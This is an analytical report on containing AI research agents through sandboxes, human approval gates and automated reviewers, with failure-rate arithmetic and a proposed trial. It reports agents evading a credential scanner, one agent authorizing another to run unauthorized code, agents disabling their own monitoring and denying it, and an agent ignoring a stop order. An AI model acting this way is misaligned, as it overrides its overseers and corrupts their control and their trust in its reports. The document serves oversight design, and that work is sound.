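In Bouke's model, reducing e from 0.001 to 0.00001 would lower the chance of escape over 500 attempts from 39% to about 0.5% for the agent that never stops, a large gain for little effort. But OpenAI gives no starting rate for these preliminary experiments, and the reduction may be smaller in other cases. The company changed the instructions and the software together, so it is unclear which of them helped. The agents attacked less often, but the sandbox was no stronger, so an agent that did attack might have got through just as easily.

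### What would show that a sandbox is good enough

A laboratory can test reversibility most directly by letting agents work, deleting their sandboxes, and comparing everything outside with its earlier state. It would check shared file stores, active credentials, jobs on the cluster and records of outgoing traffic. Nothing should have changed except the results it meant to keep. A note that an agent left in a package store, or an account it created, would be an effect that deleting the sandbox doesn't undo.

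The agents in this test should be at least as capable as those the sandbox will hold, and should have the same packages, credentials and cluster access. Some should be told to break out, because the test shows little about whether the boundary would hold if agents rarely try to cross it. Others should be given ordinary research tasks, including impossible ones, to measure how often they try to break out without being told to. The laboratory should also run many agents at once, because a thousand agents can use a data store to exchange messages even if the store is safe with one agent.

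The laboratory needs to log every attempt to exceed permissions, successful or not, and record whether the agent tried to stop and whether the software let it stop. Bouke proposes that published evaluations include a similar record and state whether the task was possible. With these figures, a laboratory could estimate a, b and g separately and see which needs work. If agents often try to get out but never succeed, the sandbox is working for now, but the laboratory is relying on it heavily.

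The number of tests a laboratory needs depends on the risk it is willing to accept. Suppose it plans 100,000 runs a year and an agent tries to get out in one run in 100, or 1,000 times a year. To expect no more than one escape in ten years, the laboratory needs a boundary that fails in at most one try in 10,000. Testers would need about 30,000 independent attacks without a success to be 95% confident that the boundary meets that limit, by the same 3/n rule as for clean runs.

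Even that would apply only to the agents that carried out the attacks. A stronger model may find a flaw that all of them missed, as OpenAI's agents did in a sandbox that had passed its tests. The laboratory therefore has to repeat the attacks for each substantially more capable model, and whenever it adds a package service or storage connection.

An acceptable failure rate also depends on how much damage an escape could do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate arguments for reversible and irreversible threats from the company's own use of its models, and lists sandboxing among the measures that block harmful actions. It makes sense for a laboratory to draw the same distinction when deciding what to put in a sandbox. If a small test model leaks, the laboratory loses little, but if the sandbox holds the weights of an unreleased model, even one failure in 10,000 tries may be too many.

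An agent doesn't always need the weight files themselves. A laboratory could keep unreleased weights in a separate training service that accepts data and settings from the agent, runs the training and returns only the scores. The agent could then study and improve a model without being able to read its weights. This would rule out some experiments, such as those that examine individual weights. The service would also need protection against the same kinds of attack as OpenAI's software store. But an agent that escaped from its sandbox would have to break into a second system before it could send the weights anywhere.

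## Does human approval come in time?

Research has to leave the sandbox at some point. An agent submits a job to a shared cluster, merges code that other people use, or publishes a result. A laboratory can place an approval step in front of each of these actions, so that nothing happens until a person agrees. This preserves the chance to turn back only under four conditions:

- The approval comes before the step that nobody can undo.
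- The approver can tell what the step will do.
- Requests are few enough to read.
- The agent cannot proceed without an answer.

Timing approval requests correctly is mostly an engineering problem, but getting people to read and understand them is harder. Nearly all the evidence on that comes from programmers and members of the public, not from AI laboratories.

### Approving first or pausing later

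Monitoring doesn't make the agent wait, as approval does, but it can easily catch a problem too late. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions while the agent works. The system can stop the conversation if it finds a problem, but by then the agent may have completed the action, and stopping does not undo it. The guide therefore tells developers to keep using human approval for consequential actions.

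The rule that OpenAI adopted for its own research after the Hugging Face break-in has the same limit. Monitors should send the most severe alerts within 30 minutes of detecting the activity, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of receiving the alert that the alert is false. Up to an hour may therefore pass before anyone stops the agent.

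A pause within an hour could have interrupted much of the Hugging Face attack, which unfolded over days. The rule also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which might have changed the outcome in June, when staff let a test continue after a genuine alert. But one terabyte of model weights, compressed 16-fold, can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over eight minutes. A pause can limit harm that builds up over hours, but if a single command can do the damage, a person has to review it before it runs.

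### What the approver can see

An approval request often shows a command but not its effects. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 31 of them, the problem was partly caused by an approval request that gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. Of the cases of harm or demonstrated attack with a known outcome, 40% were unrecoverable. The share is probably lower in ordinary use, because people rarely publish reports about files they quickly restored.

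Clear descriptions of proposed actions help human approvers less than one might hope. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant that proposed 18 actions in plain language, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested.

People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. One unrequested action permanently deleted an old timesheet, and 12 of 34 people approved it. In another group, a model let harmless actions through and sent the rest to the person. The model flagged all seven unrequested actions, but people blocked only 53.9% of them.

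Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who decided on every action. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask me", so most decisions came back to them, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw.

Nobody in the experiment could lose a real file, and some of the unrequested actions were arguably helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. Engineers guarding their own data would probably do better than the participants. But most commands on a computing cluster are much harder to understand than "permanently delete an old work timesheet."

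The practitioners' study *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that approval requests could show whether people can recover from an action. An approver would learn far more from "Delete this folder; no backup exists; another team opened it yesterday" than from the command alone. The surrounding software should look up these facts, because an agent trying to finish its task may describe the step too favorably.

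Zhong and colleagues built a file system that shows people the effects of an agent's commands instead of the commands themselves. It holds back the agent's changes until the user has reviewed them, so a deleted file still exists when the user learns of the deletion. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage, and in the other three the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted people less.

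This is better than asking for approval of each command, but it works only for files. Reading a password can't be undone, so the file system requires approval before sensitive reads. Messages to outsiders also need a separate check before they are sent.

An approver can know exactly what a step will do and still misjudge whether it is wise. For example, they may know which weights a command will publish but rely on a safety assessment with an error that every reviewer missed.

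### How many steps need a person

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best figures on how often agents take irreversible steps. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers who connect their own software to its models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending an email. Claude judged each call from its context. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

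The first figure is an upper limit, since Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. A person can also be involved without approving the action. The 0.8% figure could be too high, because Claude couldn't always distinguish real actions from tests, or too low, because deleting a file looks reversible unless one knows that no backup exists. Waghmare and Sufi labeled about a fifth of their 536 tools irreversible, but agents presumably mostly use harmless ones, such as those that read files.

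These figures may not apply to laboratories, because the sample covers customers' use and not research inside AI companies, where agents may be able to reach unreleased weights and large clusters. People were involved in 67% of calls for complex work, compared with 87% for the simplest tasks, and research is mostly complex work. Anthropic reports only that, when its own staff used its coding agent, Claude Code, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

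If the 0.8% figure nevertheless holds for a laboratory whose agents take 5,000 actions a day, then 5,000 × 0.008 = 40 of those actions would need human approval. At three minutes each, one person could review them in two hours. Reviewing all 5,000 would take 250 hours, or a full day's work for about 31 people.

The laboratory therefore needs a filter to find the 40 irreversible steps each day. If the filter misses 5% of them, two a day go through without review, or about 730 a year. Most would be harmless, because agents usually do what people want. If one in 100 is a mistake, the laboratory should expect about seven permanent mistakes a year. It could tolerate seven badly worded emails, but not seven uploads of unreleased weights.

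A filter that misses fewer unauthorized actions usually interrupts more ordinary ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for this feature's automated reviewer. Its quick first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. A slower second stage, which rechecked the flagged actions, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The table applies these rates to the 5,000 actions.

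| Filter | Requests a day | Irreversible steps missed a day |
|---|---|---|
| None; a person sees everything | 5,000 | 0 |
| Quick stage only | about 459 | about 3 |
| Both stages | about 53 | about 7 |

This is only an illustration, because Anthropic designed the reviewer to find unauthorized actions, which are not always irreversible. Anthropic also tested it on only 52 real examples, so the true miss rate for both stages could be from about 9% to 30%.

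### Approval as a habit

The calculation assumes that a person reads each request, and people often don't. Claude Code users accept 93% of requests, according to Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode, and 97% according to its later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, which suggests that they check plans more carefully than individual commands.

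For a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. Partway through each coding session, the vendor replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time. Their catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

In the published counts, the human tester stopped only six commands that the automated reviewer let through. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 937 for the reviewer alone.

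Anthropic had a commercial reason to show that its reviewer beats human approval, and the testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment. An engineer who could lose a month of results would surely catch more than 13.6%. The drop over a session is harder to dismiss, since a laboratory's staff would answer approval requests for months.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than others. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, so this doesn't show that knowing about the risks makes developers careless. The survey also relied on volunteers describing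 their own habits.

*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that people may keep approving an agent's requests out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, and not necessarily because they trust it more. Many people eventually turn the requests off. In Anthropic's February study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

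More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in as they gain experience, and it advises regulators against requiring approval of every action. This makes sense for work people can undo, but a user who steps in when something looks wrong is often reacting to an action that has already happened.

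More output also means more to review. If the laboratory's agents took 10,000 actions a day instead of 5,000, about 80 would need human approval. A single approver who handled them in one sitting would go past 50 requests, the point after which the testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands. If the share of the agents' code changes that people later reversed didn't rise, that would be weak evidence that review had kept up. That share includes only changes that somebody noticed were bad and could still undo, so it couldn't show how approvers handle twice as many irreversible steps.

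### When an agent doesn't wait

An approval gate has to be part of the software that carries out the action, because an agent may not follow an instruction to ask first. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and ignored an order to stop.

Many such gates cover only some of the ways an agent can take an action. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent could use the command line to do what its other tools prohibited. For example, if a tool refused to open a file, the agent could still print the file's contents with an ordinary command.

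*Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents also look for another way to proceed after a refusal. This is useful if someone refuses access to a password that the task doesn't need. But a person who refuses one command for deleting a dataset probably objects to the deletion itself. The approval requirement should therefore apply to the dataset, whichever command the agent uses.

Approval must also come from someone entitled to give it. During the Hugging Face attack, one of OpenAI's agents hesitated to run unauthorized code on the company's systems. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorization and continued. A laboratory can prevent such mistakes by withholding the necessary password or key from the agent until a named person approves that exact action, even if that means waiting overnight.

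The agent must not be able to change the safeguards either. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one had then denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

### Acceptable steps, unacceptable result

When approvers see only one request at a time, they can agree to every step of a plan that nobody would have approved as a whole. Suppose an agent asks one engineer for permission to compress a folder, another for permission to copy the archive to shared storage, and a third for permission to open that storage to a research partner. Each request is normal on its own, but together they give the partner access to unreleased model weights.

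OpenAI described a related case in July 2026. An agent working on a problem noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and it tried to retrieve them. A scanner blocked the attempt because it recognized a credential. The agent disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer recognized it, and wrote in its notes that it was doing this to get around the scanner. The scanner checked only the immediate input, but someone who followed the whole attempt could have seen the agent's purpose.

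Permissions that last beyond one action create a similar gap. Zhong and colleagues show an example in which an agent asks to replace one word in a file, and the user can choose never to be asked about that editing command again. The edit is trivial, but the same command can rewrite almost any file on the machine. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had turned off permission checks at some point or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

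People can't reread days of work before every approval. A monitor that tracks the agent's whole trajectory can flag when someone should look, and the approval request can include a short history of what the agent has copied, how much data it has sent, and which requests people have refused. Human approval works best at the last step before the effect becomes permanent. In the example, that step is opening the storage to the partner, when an approver could see that the archive contains weights.

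### Four designs

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps scientists run large computations on shared clusters. Its agent asks for approval before only some actions. By default, it can read freely and edit files in the user's own workflow and data folders, but it must ask before it writes anywhere else or submits a workflow to the cluster. It must ask about submissions even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

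Requiring approval need not slow research down much. In one case, after two runs of a black-hole imaging workflow failed, the agent found the cause and, with the user's approval, rebuilt the missing software and resubmitted the workflow. The next run succeeded less than an hour after the first failure, and the user wrote only two messages. So far, though, the system's main users have been its developers and their collaborators, and they have not measured how many bad submissions the approvals stop.

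In automated review with escalation, a model reviews actions in place of a person. When Anthropic's reviewer blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over. Inside Anthropic, the reviewer stopped an agent that had tried to kill processes across about 2,000 containers and had prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.

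The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue it into a bad decision. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A request to "clean up" a code change, for instance, does not authorize overwriting its history. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

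| Design | What waits for a person | Works best against | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Everything | Any harmful step, if people read the request | People stop reading |
| Approval of writes and submissions, as in PegasusAI Studio | Submissions, and changes outside the user's project folders | Unauthorized training runs; changes to the agent's own permissions | Data without a backup in the project folders; secrets the agent can read |
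| Automated review with escalation | Actions the reviewer keeps blocking | Frequent, recognizable dangers such as mass deletion | Steps the reviewer wrongly believes the user authorized |
| OpenAI's 30-minute rule | Nothing in advance | Harm that builds up over hours | Harm that is complete within minutes |

A laboratory can combine these safeguards. PegasusAI Studio's gate can stop an unauthorized training run if the approver can see the data and settings, because the agent can't start a run without submitting a job. The gate does little to protect a dataset in the project folder, but a backup would allow the laboratory to restore it. An automated reviewer can handle the thousands of ordinary actions, leaving people time to read the few requests that involve publication, unreleased weights or other organizations' systems.

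### How close this comes to advice

An agent that needs a person's approval for every action is almost an advice-only system, because it can't act if the person does nothing. PegasusAI Studio has an even stricter setting, called "assist", in which the agent only answers questions and proposes changes for the user to apply.

An agent that needs approval still carries out the step itself, whereas an advice-only system leaves it to a person. Clicking "approve" takes a second, but carrying out a proposal may take several minutes, during which the person might notice, for example, that it names the wrong folder. The agent also has working tools, so a flaw in the approval gate can let it act without permission, which can't happen with an advice-only system because it has no such tools.

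Approving an agent's action also has advantages over running an AI's suggestion by hand. The agent's software can record the exact action and run it in a sandbox with narrow permissions. An engineer who pastes a suggested script into a terminal often has neither safeguard.

The difference also shrinks if people simply do what the system proposes. On Oberman's measure of how far people follow advice, someone who accepts 97% of proposals is almost just carrying out the system's decisions, whether by clicking or by typing. Anthropic lets an agent in auto mode only advise on one type of action, sending code or secrets to an outside service. Its reviewer never approves this, so a user who wants it must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

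### A trial with planted mistakes

Yan's experiment is a good model for testing which gates work, but a new version would need research staff, real projects and much more time. A laboratory could randomly assign its agents' runs to the four designs in the table and add a fifth group in which the AI only advises and staff carry out the steps. It would occasionally plant a harmful request to delete a dataset that secretly has a backup, upload decoy weights, or submit a job with altered training data. Some of these requests should be sequences in which each step looks harmless. Staff would agree to the trial in advance without knowing when a test would come.

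The main result would be the share of planted steps that each design stopped before they took effect. The laboratory should also record how long people took to notice the steps that got through, whether they could have undone them, how many legitimate actions they refused, and how much research they finished. The last two measures matter because a design that stops every planted step by preventing research isn't much use.

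The laboratory would need about 200 planted steps for each design, or 1,000 in all, to distinguish reliably between a design that stops 90% of them and one that stops 80%. With one planted step per 1,000 actions and 5,000 actions a day, the trial would take 200 days. It would take longer if a few people answered most of the requests, because their decisions would not be independent. A trial this long would have the advantage of showing whether people still read requests in the sixth month.

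The comparison with the advice-only group would matter most for choosing between the two kinds of system. If staff who carry out proposals by hand let through as many harmful ones as staff who approve them with a click, taking away an agent's tools adds little protection beyond a well-built approval gate. If they catch many more, the extra minutes are justified for steps that nobody can undo.
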